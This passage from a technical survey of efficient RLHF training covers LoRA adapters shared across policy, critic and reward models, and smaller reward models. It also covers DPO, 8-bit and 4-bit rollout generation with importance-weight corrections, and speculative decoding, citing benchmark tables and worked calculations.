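Nearly all of the remaining 57 GB consists of four sets of frozen weights, some of which are identical. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) removes the duplicates. The policy differs from the reference model only by its adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so switching off the critic's adapter recovers the reward model. This leaves two sets of frozen weights and reduces the total to about 29 GB.

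Reducing two to one requires a model that can both write text and score it. The researchers gave a single model two output layers and trained it on preference pairs with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{text}}(x, y_w) + 0.1\, L_{\text{reward}}(x, y_w, y_l).$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce the preferred response, and the second is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models. They then froze this model and added one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. Each turn of the loop in their system, Hydra-PPO, works as follows:

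1. With the policy's adapter on, the model writes responses.
2. With the critic's adapter on, it estimates the expected reward.
3. With both adapters off, one output layer gives the reference probabilities and the other gives the reward.
4. PPO updates the two adapters.

By the count above, this needs 14 + 2 × 0.64 = 15.3 GB. Measurements on eight A100s with a Llama model of 7 billion weights came close to both estimates:

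| Per processor | Adapters on four separate models | Adapters on one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the models | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB |
| Responses processed at once | 1 | 4 |
| Total memory in use | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB |
| Generating and scoring, per response | 17.23 seconds | 4.88 seconds |
| Updating, per response | 1.52 seconds | 1.59 seconds |

Time per response fell by 65%, entirely because generation and scoring became faster. Total memory use didn't fall because the researchers used the freed memory for larger batches. The baseline handled one response at a time, which is very slow, so a team that already generates large batches on separate processors would probably gain much less.

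Sharing also affected the quality of the results. With GPT-4 as judge, the shared model won 55.5% of comparisons on average, against 50.7% for four separate models with adapters. At 1.3 billion weights, however, the separate models did better, winning 56.6% against 52.3%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model lacks the capacity for both tasks. Using a single adapter for the policy and the critic made training unstable and left the 7-billion-weight policy worse than one trained without reinforcement learning. The shared model also has to learn from preference pairs, so ordinary written demonstrations can't be used for that step.

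The researchers never ran PPO on all the weights, so their experiments don't show whether LoRA reduces quality compared with full training. They estimated the memory use of full training, 220 GB per processor, by scaling up from the smaller model.

### Google's comparison with full training

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made that comparison at Google on six datasets. They used LoRA for the reward model, the policy and the critic, training less than 0.2% of the weights. All the rewards came from learned reward models, some trained on preference pairs and others on labels for single responses.

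| Task | Reward model accuracy: full, LoRA | Speed-up of reward-model training | Policy's score: full, LoRA | Speed-up of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 76.6%, 78.7% | 1.6 | 96.6%, 98.2% | 1.3 |
| Helpful answers | 83.2%, 82.2% | 1.5 | 63.0%, 61.3% | 1.15 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 78.7%, 79.7% | 1.7 | 87.0%, 86.5% | 1.15 |
| Summaries of messages | not reported | not reported | 73.2%, 75.5% | 1.05 |
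| Operating a phone | 93.1%, 91.8% | 1.9 | 81.6%, 86.4% | 1.2 |
| Questions about images | not comparable | 1.15 | 5.5 and 3.9 points above the starting model | 1.24 |

The policies were about equally good on most tasks. The researchers used a larger language model, PaLM 2 L, to judge the text tasks, and checked its judgments against people's on only 50 samples. They report that reward-model training was up to 90% faster and reinforcement learning up to 30% faster, which means they took up to 47% and 23% less time. Peak memory fell by up to 50% and 27% respectively according to the abstract, but by up to 57% and 26% according to the detailed results.

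Reinforcement learning gained less because LoRA speeds up only the updates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, counts the arithmetic for one matrix with $N$ rows and columns. Full training needs $N^2$ multiplications to compute the layer's output, another $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers, and a third $N^2$ to compute the gradient of $W$. LoRA skips the third and adds a little work for the adapter:

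$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} \approx \frac{2}{3}.$$

With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, the exact figure is 67%. By the earlier rough count, the update takes three of the five units of arithmetic in each turn of the loop. LoRA reduces the update to about two units and the whole turn to about four. The saving in time is often smaller, because generation still runs the whole model and takes a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

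Google's timings of reinforcement learning include generation and scoring, while its timings of reward-model training cover only the learning step. On the Reddit summaries, LoRA made reward-model training 1.7 times as fast and reinforcement learning 1.15 times as fast. If LoRA also made the policy's updates 1.7 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that updates took about a third of the running time without LoRA. Even instant updates would then have made the run only about 1.5 times as fast.

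Adapters save more when developers also use their small size elsewhere in the system, as Hydra-PPO does by training with larger batches. In distributed training, a trainer could send only the 40 million adapter weights instead of the whole policy. At 2 bytes per weight, each update would be 80 MB instead of 14 GB.

### Where LoRA matches full training and where it falls short

Most tests since 2025 have used verifiable rewards. In the test most favourable to LoRA, Thinking Machines trained models of 8 billion weights on maths problems and found that LoRA learned as well as full training, even at rank 1. Its article attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. Each response receives a single reward, which carries about one bit if the answer is marked only right or wrong. With 10,000 problems and 32 responses to each, the model has at most about 320,000 bits to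 learn, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights.

The argument should also apply to RLHF. A learned reward can take many values, but if only 16 levels matter, each response provides 4 bits of information, or 1.3 million bits for a run of the same size. A preference label provides at most one bit, which may be why the rank made little difference to the accuracy of Google's reward models.

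Having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will work, however. The equal results depended on two choices: putting adapters on all the layers, and using a learning rate about ten times as high as for full training. Other experiments made different choices and got less consistent results:

- Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on maths. The average score was 40.5% before training, 42.5% with LoRA and 44.9% with full training. They used the same learning rate throughout, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%. Contrary to Thinking Machines, they found that rank 1 was too restrictive.
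- Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the opposite problem. For Qwen 3 8B on hard maths problems, accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% at ranks 1 to 32, dropped to 73% at rank 64 and collapsed to under 5% at rank 128. Larger batches didn't help. They attribute the conflict with Thinking Machines to differences in batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates.
- *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on failed attempts, used rank 128 without a collapse and kept 97.8% of full training's score on the 2024 AIME.

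A rank between 8 and 32 therefore seems a safer starting point than either extreme.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, training a model of about 7 billion weights by changing only 13 numbers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Harder problems required more trained weights. For a maths model of the same size, training 100,352 weights gave an average of 55.0% over six tests, compared with 59.5% for full training. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 30% and 40%. The Qwen models used may also have been trained on similar problems before, which would make small adjustments look more powerful than they are. Such tiny adapters also do little to reduce the memory needed for training. Going from 40 million trained weights to 13 saves 0.64 GB, while the frozen model still takes up 14 GB.

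There is less evidence for rewards based on preferences, and it is older. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which PPO with LoRA equalled or slightly beat full training on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. In Google's study, LoRA fell short mainly on the smallest language model, where it won 31.7% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, against 48.4% for full training. On the phone task, a rank-1 adapter did not improve on the starting model, while a rank-16 adapter added almost nine points. Google put adapters only on the attention layers, which also did worse in Thinking Machines' experiments, so adapters on every layer might have narrowed these gaps.

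LoRA also changes the weights less than full training does. In a comparison described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), its total change was about a seventh as large, and it left the input and output layers unchanged. This could be an advantage for RLHF, since large drift makes the reward model less reliable. But the usual penalty measures drift in the policy's output, and a small change in the weights doesn't always mean a small change in what the model writes.

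### Smaller reward models

A team can also save memory by making the reward model smaller than the policy. DeepSpeed-Chat used a reward model of 350 million weights with a policy of 13 billion. If the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, it is smaller too. Together, the reward model and critic then need 6.3 GB, instead of the 26 + 208 = 234 GB they would need at 13 billion weights each.

The HybridFlow tests included the reverse arrangement, on the expectation that larger reward models align the policy better. The summarisation experiments on asynchronous training give some support for this, since a larger reward model reduced overoptimisation. But recent results suggest that good preference data can largely make up for a reward model's small size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained small reward models on 26 million preference pairs. People carefully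 checked part of the data, and language models used those judgements to guide their labelling and filtering of the rest.

| Reward model | Weights | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Earlier Skywork, on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1 |
| Earlier Skywork, on Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 71.2 |
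| INF-ORM, on Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 73.8 |

The new model with 1.7 billion weights beat the 70-billion-weight model on five of the seven tests. Within the new series, larger models still scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The two earlier Skywork models learned from the same 80,000 pairs, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), and more than tripling the size added only 2.1 points. The new 8-billion-weight model scored 10.2 points higher than the earlier one of the same size, although part of that gain may come from the newer base model.

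A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 17 reward models by using each to train the same 8-billion-weight policy with PPO. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but all the decent to good ones, with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5, gave similar results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score. A small reward model from the policy's own family may therefore work better than a large one from another family, though these experiments didn't vary size alone.

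Distillation is another way to get a small reward model. A large reward model labels many pairs, and a small one learns from those labels, as in the asynchronous summarisation experiments. Producing the labels takes only computing, but the small model also learns its teacher's mistakes. Few published studies compare distilled reward models with their teachers in a full RLHF run. One public model with "distill" in its name, which *AdaJudge* uses as a baseline, has 8 billion weights, but only its final scoring layer is trained. This reduces the computation needed for training but not for scoring.

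### Removing a model or the whole loop

Like GRPO, an algorithm called ReMax does without the critic. It writes one extra response by always choosing the most probable token, and subtracts that response's reward:

$$A = r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

Both algorithms work with learned rewards. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports GRPO runs that train policies of 4 and 9 billion weights using a reward model of 8 billion. The drawback of both algorithms is that they generate extra responses, which lengthens the slowest stage of the loop.

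Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in its original form, removes the critic, the reward model and generation. It starts from a mathematical fact about the RLHF objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

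$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

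Training adjusts the policy directly to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy makes the preferred response ten times as probable as the reference model does and the rejected response a tenth as probable. The formula then gives a 61% chance that a person prefers the first response.

The savings from removing models overlap with those from adapters. For models of 7 billion weights and rank-16 adapters, the counts are:

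| Algorithm | All weights trained | Adapters, separate frozen models | Adapters, one shared frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 GB | 57.3 GB | 15.3 GB |
| GRPO or ReMax | 140 GB | 42.6 GB | 14.6 GB |
| DPO | 126 GB | 28.6 GB | 14.6 GB |

Removing the critic saves 112 GB of memory when training all the weights, but only 0.64 GB when the critic is an adapter on a shared model. So with shared models, the main reason to choose GRPO or DPO is computing time or simplicity rather than memory. DPO has the clearest time advantage because its training doesn't require generating responses.

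Whether DPO gives up quality depends on the comparison. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* cites higher rewards for DPO than for PPO on film-review sentiment (0.72 against 0.53) and Reddit summaries (−0.20 against −0.26). In *RewardBench 2*, the starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks and a DPO version averaged 60.3. PPO with most decent reward models did about as well as DPO, and the best PPO run did better. *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes that DPO can also be sensitive to the quality of the model it starts from. Because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, it gets no feedback on the new responses the policy would write as it improves. Online DPO restores that feedback, but it again requires generating responses and running a reward model.

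DPO still needs a preference label for every training pair, made in advance by a person or another model. For a team that collects its own labels from people, switching from PPO to DPO can remove most of the GPU-hours without changing what the team pays annotators.

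## Generating responses with a compressed model

LoRA reduces the memory that training needs, but the processor still has to read all of the policy's weights for every token it generates. Developers can reduce the reading time by generating responses with a compressed copy of the policy, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The trainer then uses these responses to update the original policy, which differs slightly from the compressed copy that generated them.

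### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. In a simple scheme with $b$ bits, the list consists of whole numbers multiplied by a common scale $s$:

$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}, \qquad Q(W) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{W}{s}\right).$$

Suppose the largest of four weights is 0.254. With 8 bits, the scale is 0.254/127 = 0.002. A weight of −0.0831 is −41.55 times the scale, so the computer stores −42 and later reads it as −0.084. A weight of 0.0006 rounds to zero.

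Most recent systems use an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8. The usual version has one bit for the sign, four for the power of two and three for the position between one power and the next. Its largest value is 448, so the scale here is 0.254/448. Its values lie closer together near zero, which preserves small weights better:

| Original weight | 8-bit whole numbers | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit whole numbers |
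|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2540 | 0.2540 | 0.2540 | 0.2540 |
| −0.0831 | −0.0840 | −0.0816 | −0.0726 |
| 0.0127 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0 |

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale. Developers therefore divide each matrix into blocks, each with its own scale. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia report on 8-bit generation, uses blocks of 128 × 128 weights.

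A policy of 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A processor that reads memory at 2,000 GB per second needs 7, 3.5 or 1.75 milliseconds to read it once. Smaller weights also leave more memory for the caches of unfinished responses, so the processor can work on more responses at once. If the software rounds the intermediate results to 8 bits too, newer processors such as the H100 can do the arithmetic up to twice as fast. The whole generation stage speeds up by less than that, partly because the processor also has to read the caches, which usually stay at 16 bits.

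### One training step with an 8-bit generator

In the system that Qiu and colleagues describe, each step works as follows:

1. The software rounds the trainer's latest weights to 8 bits and loads them into the generation program. It leaves the output layer at 16 bits, because errors there directly change the probabilities of the next token.
2. The 8-bit copy writes the responses and records the probability it gave each token.
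3. A reward model or a checking program scores the responses.
4. The 16-bit policy reads the same responses and computes its own probability for each token.
5. The optimiser updates the high-precision weights, and the next step replaces the 8-bit copy.

The updates need high precision because a typical update changes a weight by only about 0.000003, while neighbouring 8-bit values in the whole-number example are 0.002 apart. A weight would need more than 600 such updates in the same direction to move from one 8-bit value to the next.

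The rounding also has to be fast, since it happens at every step. More careful methods use sample data to choose the scales. This calibration can take tens of minutes even for a model of 8 billion weights, according to *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses 8 bits for both generation and training. That would take far more time than 8-bit generation saves.

### Why rounding makes the data off-policy

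Rounding changes the policy's output slightly. If the 16-bit policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the 8-bit copy gives it 49.5%, the token's importance weight is 50/49.5, or about 1.01. The responses are therefore off-policy even if their staleness is zero. For a response of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_8(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the 16-bit policy and $\pi_8$ its 8-bit copy.

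Suppose the two probabilities typically differ by 1%, upwards or downwards at random. Many of the differences cancel, but the spread of $\log w$ still grows with the square root of the length. Treating $\log w$ as normally distributed gives an effective sample size of about $e^{-0.0001\,T}$:

| Tokens in the response | Typical factor by which the weight differs from 1 | Value of 100 responses, in fresh ones |
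|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.2 | 96 |
| 4,000 | 1.9 | 67 |
| 20,000 | 4.1 | 14 |

Errors are much worse when they are all in the same direction. A difference of 0.1% per token, always upwards, gives an 8,000-token response a weight of about 3,000.

This mismatch should affect RLHF on ordinary conversation much less than reasoning runs, because conversational responses typically have a few hundred tokens, whereas reasoning runs often allow 16,000 or 20,000. However, the reward model in RLHF adds errors of its own.

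The usual remedy, as in LlamaRL, is to weight each token by its own ratio, up to a cap. This avoids the extreme products in the table, but the correction is incomplete because it doesn't account for how a different token early in a response changes the rest of it.

### How much time 8 bits save

Qiu and colleagues, Xi and colleagues, and Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, a study of adaptive corrections, all measured 8-bit generation with verifiable rewards, mostly on maths problems. Their speed-ups for the generation stage are modest:

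| Source | Model | Speed-up of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 billion weights, with an 8-bit cache | 1.44 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 30 billion weights, mixture-of-experts | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Xi and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| Xi and colleagues | 32 billion weights, split across two processors | 1.29 to 1.33 |
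| Xi and colleagues | 32 billion weights, split across four processors | 1.07 to 1.10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 1.13 to 1.28 |

Quantising the weights speeds up larger models more, because processing the weights takes up a larger share of their generation time. The speedup shrinks when a model is split across more processors, since quantisation doesn't reduce the time they spend communicating.

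A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The 30-billion-weight model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, but the processors must store all 30 billion. Halving that storage frees a lot of memory for caches, which helps explain this model's larger gain.

For the 8-billion-weight model, compressing only the cache made generation 1.38 times as fast, while compressing only the weights made it about 1.2 times as fast. With responses of up to 20,000 tokens, the 16-bit run repeatedly ran out of cache space and had to interrupt responses. Ordinary conversations need much smaller caches, so RLHF would probably gain less from compressing the cache.

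Xi and colleagues also timed the whole training step for a model of 8 billion weights, using 8 bits for both training and generation. The step ran 1.16 times as fast, taking about 14% less time, and the training phase ran 1.41 times as fast. If generation takes three quarters of the step, as it roughly did in their profile, each phase accounts for about half of the saving by Amdahl's law. With 8-bit generation alone, the step would have run only about 1.07 times as fast.

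### When 8-bit generation damages learning

Xi and colleagues compared three versions of GRPO training: 16 bits throughout, 8 bits for generation only, and 8 bits for both generation and training. The scores below are averages over maths and science tests.

| Model and maximum response length | 16 bits throughout | 8-bit generation only | 8 bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
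| Qwen 2.5 7B, 8,000 tokens | 56.9 | did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B Base, 8,000 tokens | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 16,000 tokens | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B Base, 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B Base, 16,000 tokens, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

In a separate series of runs, 8-bit generation did no harm with responses up to 4,000 tokens, but it fell behind at 8,000 and collapsed within 20 steps at 16,000. Xi and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding errors that accumulate over long responses, and to difficult problems, where the model's token predictions are less certain. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 failed at 8,000 tokens but not at 16,000. Using 8 bits for both stages worked much better, though it still lowered scores by up to 3 points at the longer limit.

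Qiu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about 8-bit generation with 16-bit training. They allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens and applied a correction that capped each token's importance weight at 2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way learned about as well as one that used 16 bits throughout, but accuracy fell noticeably without the correction.

The correction was not always enough for the mixture-of-experts model. One run kept pace with its 16-bit counterpart, but in a later experiment the gap between the 8-bit copy and the trained policy widened until training crashed at around step 700. The router is the likely cause, because a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert, which changes the output far more than the error itself would. Keeping the router at 16 bits reduced the mismatch, but the run that crashed already used a 16-bit router.

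Using 8 bits for training as well as generation prevented the crash, and the model finished with about the same accuracy as the 16-bit run. This agrees with the results of Xi and colleagues, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant speed-up of the training stage, so stability was the main benefit. When Qiu and colleagues stored gradients in an 8-bit format with a maximum of 448, some gradients exceeded that limit and training collapsed after about 500 steps. A less precise 8-bit format with a maximum of 57,344 worked.

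### Adjusting the correction during training

Zhou and colleagues kept 16-bit training but varied the strength of the correction. They observed that rounding noise can help early in training by making the policy try more varied responses, and that it does more harm once the policy has become more certain. Their method, adaptive importance sampling (AIS), replaces the advantage $A$ with

$$\hat{A} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{w} - 1)\big]\,A,$$

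where $\bar{w}$ is the capped importance weight. If $\alpha$ is 0 there is no correction, and if it is 1 the correction applies in full.

The method sets $\alpha$ for each batch from the effective sample size and the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose the effective sample size is 0.64 and the average difference is half of a chosen threshold. Then $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{0.64} \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and a response with a capped weight of 1.5 has its advantage multiplied by 1.2. Another term lowers $\alpha$ if the weights make the updates too noisy.

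| Model and test | 16-bit generation | 8-bit, no correction | 8-bit, fixed cap | 8-bit, AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, GSM8K | 89.8 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 26.8 | 34.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, MATH500 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, AIME 2025 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

Across six tests on each of the two models, AIS beat 16-bit generation in eight of the twelve comparisons and came within one point in the others. The AIME results warrant caution because the competition has only 30 problems. The 6.6-point lead for Qwen 3 amounts to two problems, and the fixed cap's 2.5-point shortfall amounts to less than one. The MATH500 result, based on 500 problems, is stronger evidence that a fixed cap can be inadequate.

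The abstract reports a speed-up of 1.5 to 2.76 times, but the highest figure comes from LLaDA, a diffusion model, which refines a whole text repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. LLaDA does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, so it benefits more from faster 8-bit arithmetic. The Qwen model's speed-up was at most 1.28 times.

These results all suggest that uncorrected 8-bit generation is risky for long responses and hard problems. The conclusions differ mainly because the researchers tested different remedies. Xi and colleagues' 8-bit-generation runs apparently used no importance-weight correction, so their collapses don't show that a corrected run would fail. Qiu and colleagues recorded a crash even with correction, so correction has limits, at least for mixture-of-experts models. For an ordinary model, 8-bit generation with capped weights is a reasonable first choice,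 provided the team tracks the gap between the two copies. For a mixture-of-experts model, using 8 bits for both stages looks safer. None of the three studies tested a reward model fitted to human preferences.

### Going down to 4 bits

*QeRL* (2025) avoids most of the mismatch by combining quantisation with LoRA. It stores the policy's original weights in 4 bits and freezes them, then trains 16-bit adapters on top. Generation and training both use the same 4-bit weights, which need to be quantised only once because they never change.

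The format, NVFP4, gives every 16 weights a shared 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 32 billion weights then needs about 18 GB instead of 64 GB, and the researchers could train one on a single 80 GB H100. For a model with 7 billion weights, each step ran 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA at a batch size of 2, but only 1.2 times as fast at a batch size of 8. In a larger batch, each read of the weights serves more responses, so shrinking the weights saves less time. A large cluster that generates many responses at once may therefore gain little speed.

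Compressing a model doesn't always make it faster. QLoRA, an older method that uses a different 4-bit format, used slightly less memory than QeRL but ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA, because the processor had to convert the model's compressed weights through a lookup table before every multiplication.

On maths problems with verifiable rewards, the 4-bit models with added noise scored higher than 16-bit LoRA at all three sizes. With rounding noise only, the largest model fell slightly behind:

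| Weights | 16-bit LoRA | QeRL, rounding noise only | QeRL, with added noise | Full 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| 14 billion | 40.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| 32 billion | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.6 | 46.2 |

The researchers attribute the gains to exploration. Rounding makes the probabilities of different tokens more even, so the model tries a wider range of answers. They therefore add random noise and reduce it as training proceeds. The noise helped the two larger models but not the smallest. In RLHF, wider exploration could also lead the policy to unusual responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly.

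*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that GRPO runs with 4-bit training and 8- or 16-bit generation reached the same average reward as a 16-bit run. According to Zhou and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek V4 generated rollouts in 4 bits, which suggests that 4-bit generation is already used at large scale.

Pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them, could also compress the generator. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to reduce the resources each rollout uses, including lower precision and smaller caches, but does not list pruned weights. The nearest equivalents are Sparrow, Sparse-RL and SMD, which shrink the cache used by long responses. Discarding part of the cache also changes the probabilities of later tokens, so these methods need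 a correction too.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the policy's probabilities. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass. The processor reads the policy's weights once per pass, so if the policy accepts several tokens, one reading is enough for all of them.

Let $p(z)$ be the probability the draft model gives a token $z$, and $q(z)$ the probability the policy gives it. The acceptance rule, which *SPEC-RL* (2025) states in this form, accepts a proposed token with probability

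$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right).$$

After a rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, choosing each token $z$ with probability proportional to $\max(0, q(z)-p(z))$.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft model proposes A 70% of the time and B 30%, but the policy would choose each half the time. The rule accepts A with probability 5/7, so A appears in 0.7 × 5/7 = 50% of cases. It always accepts B, which accounts for another 30%. In the remaining 20%, it rejects A and writes B. The final text contains each token half the time, exactly as if the policy had written it alone. In general,

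$$\min\big(p(z), q(z)\big) + \max\big(0,\, q(z)-p(z)\big) = q(z).$$

In speculative decoding, a poor draft model slows generation but doesn't distort the training data, because the full model checks the draft model's tokens. An 8-bit generator has no such check, so its errors enter the responses. Speculative decoding doesn't remove any existing mismatch between the generation software and the training software.

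Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested speculative decoding with GRPO on maths problems with verifiable rewards. They used 32 GB200 processors and two versions of Qwen 3 8B, a base model and one already trained to reason. The draft model proposed three tokens at a time.

| | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
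| Generation, ordinary | 100.0 seconds | 133.6 seconds |
| Generation, speculative | 56.6 seconds | 87.0 seconds |
| Whole step, ordinary | 151.2 seconds | 185.3 seconds |
| Whole step, speculative | 107.5 seconds | 137.4 seconds |
| Speed-up of the whole step | 1.41 | 1.35 |

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose in almost the same way with and without speculation. The base model produced an average of 3.32 tokens per pass, but generation was only 1.8 times as fast, because drafting and checking also take time. Longer drafts slowed generation. With seven proposed tokens, the base model produced 5.06 tokens per pass, but generation was only 1.21 times as fast as without speculation, and the reasoning model was slower than without speculation.

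Speculative decoding also helps when generation and training overlap, though less. In an asynchronous run with a staleness of 1, it reduced the time the trainer spent waiting for responses from 10.4 to 0.6 seconds per step. The whole step ran 1.24 times as fast.

### Choosing the draft length in RLHFSpec

The best draft length changes during a round of generation. When many responses are in progress, the processor is already busy, so checking extra tokens takes noticeably longer. Once only a few long responses remain, the processor has spare arithmetic capacity and can check a long draft with almost no extra time.

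Wang and colleagues built RLHFSpec around this change. The draft model proposes a tree of possible continuations, and the system chooses how many of its tokens, $n$, the policy should check. It picks the $n$ that maximises

$$\frac{\text{expected number of accepted tokens}(n)}{\text{time to draft and check}(n)}.$$

Suppose checking 6 tokens yields 3 accepted ones, and checking 24 yields 4. With few responses left, the two checks might take 10 and 11 milliseconds, so the larger one produces more tokens per millisecond. With many responses in progress, they might take 12 and 25 milliseconds, so the smaller one produces more per millisecond. RLHFSpec uses the draft model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens will be accepted, and measurements made before training to estimate how long each check will take.

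It also moves unfinished responses between copies of the policy. Moving five responses from a copy with 24 to a copy with one would raise the two copies' combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second. The system sends most of each response's cache while generation continues, so a move causes little delay.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B on eight L40S processors, in an RLHF loop with a reward model, a reference model and a critic. Compared with VeRL, generation was on average 2.10 times as fast on prompts from real conversations and 2.17 times as fast on school maths problems. The whole loop was 1.47 times as fast on the conversation prompts and 1.42 times as fast on the maths problems. In one test, ordinary speculative decoding with a fixed draft length made generation only 1.18 times as fast. Adapting the length raised this to 1.95, and moving responses as well raised it to 2.32.

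This is the most direct evidence of savings from compression in RLHF itself, but it covers only one model size and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured speed but not the quality of the finished policy. Exact acceptance is a good reason to expect the same quality, but it doesn't guarantee that the speedup will last throughout training.

### When the draft model falls behind

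A draft model learns to imitate the policy at one moment, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) both describe how a fixed draft model gradually loses accuracy, so the policy accepts fewer of its tokens. If each of three proposed tokens has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass yields an average of

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 2.95$$

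tokens, including the one that the policy always adds itself. If acceptance falls to 60%, the average is about 2.18, so generating the same text takes 36% more passes.

One solution is to keep training the draft model on the policy's latest responses. Intern-S2-Preview's developers report that acceptance rose during training with this method instead of falling. Iso and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how well the draft model matches the policy at the start. For the base model, a draft model trained on general conversations made generation 1.51 times as fast when fixed and 1.63 times as fast when updated. A draft model trained on the policy's responses to the training prompts made it 1.77 times as fast when fixed and 1.78 times as fast when updated. Training the draft model carefully beforehand may therefore be enough for a run that changes the policy only moderately, as RLHF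 with a strong penalty on drift often does.

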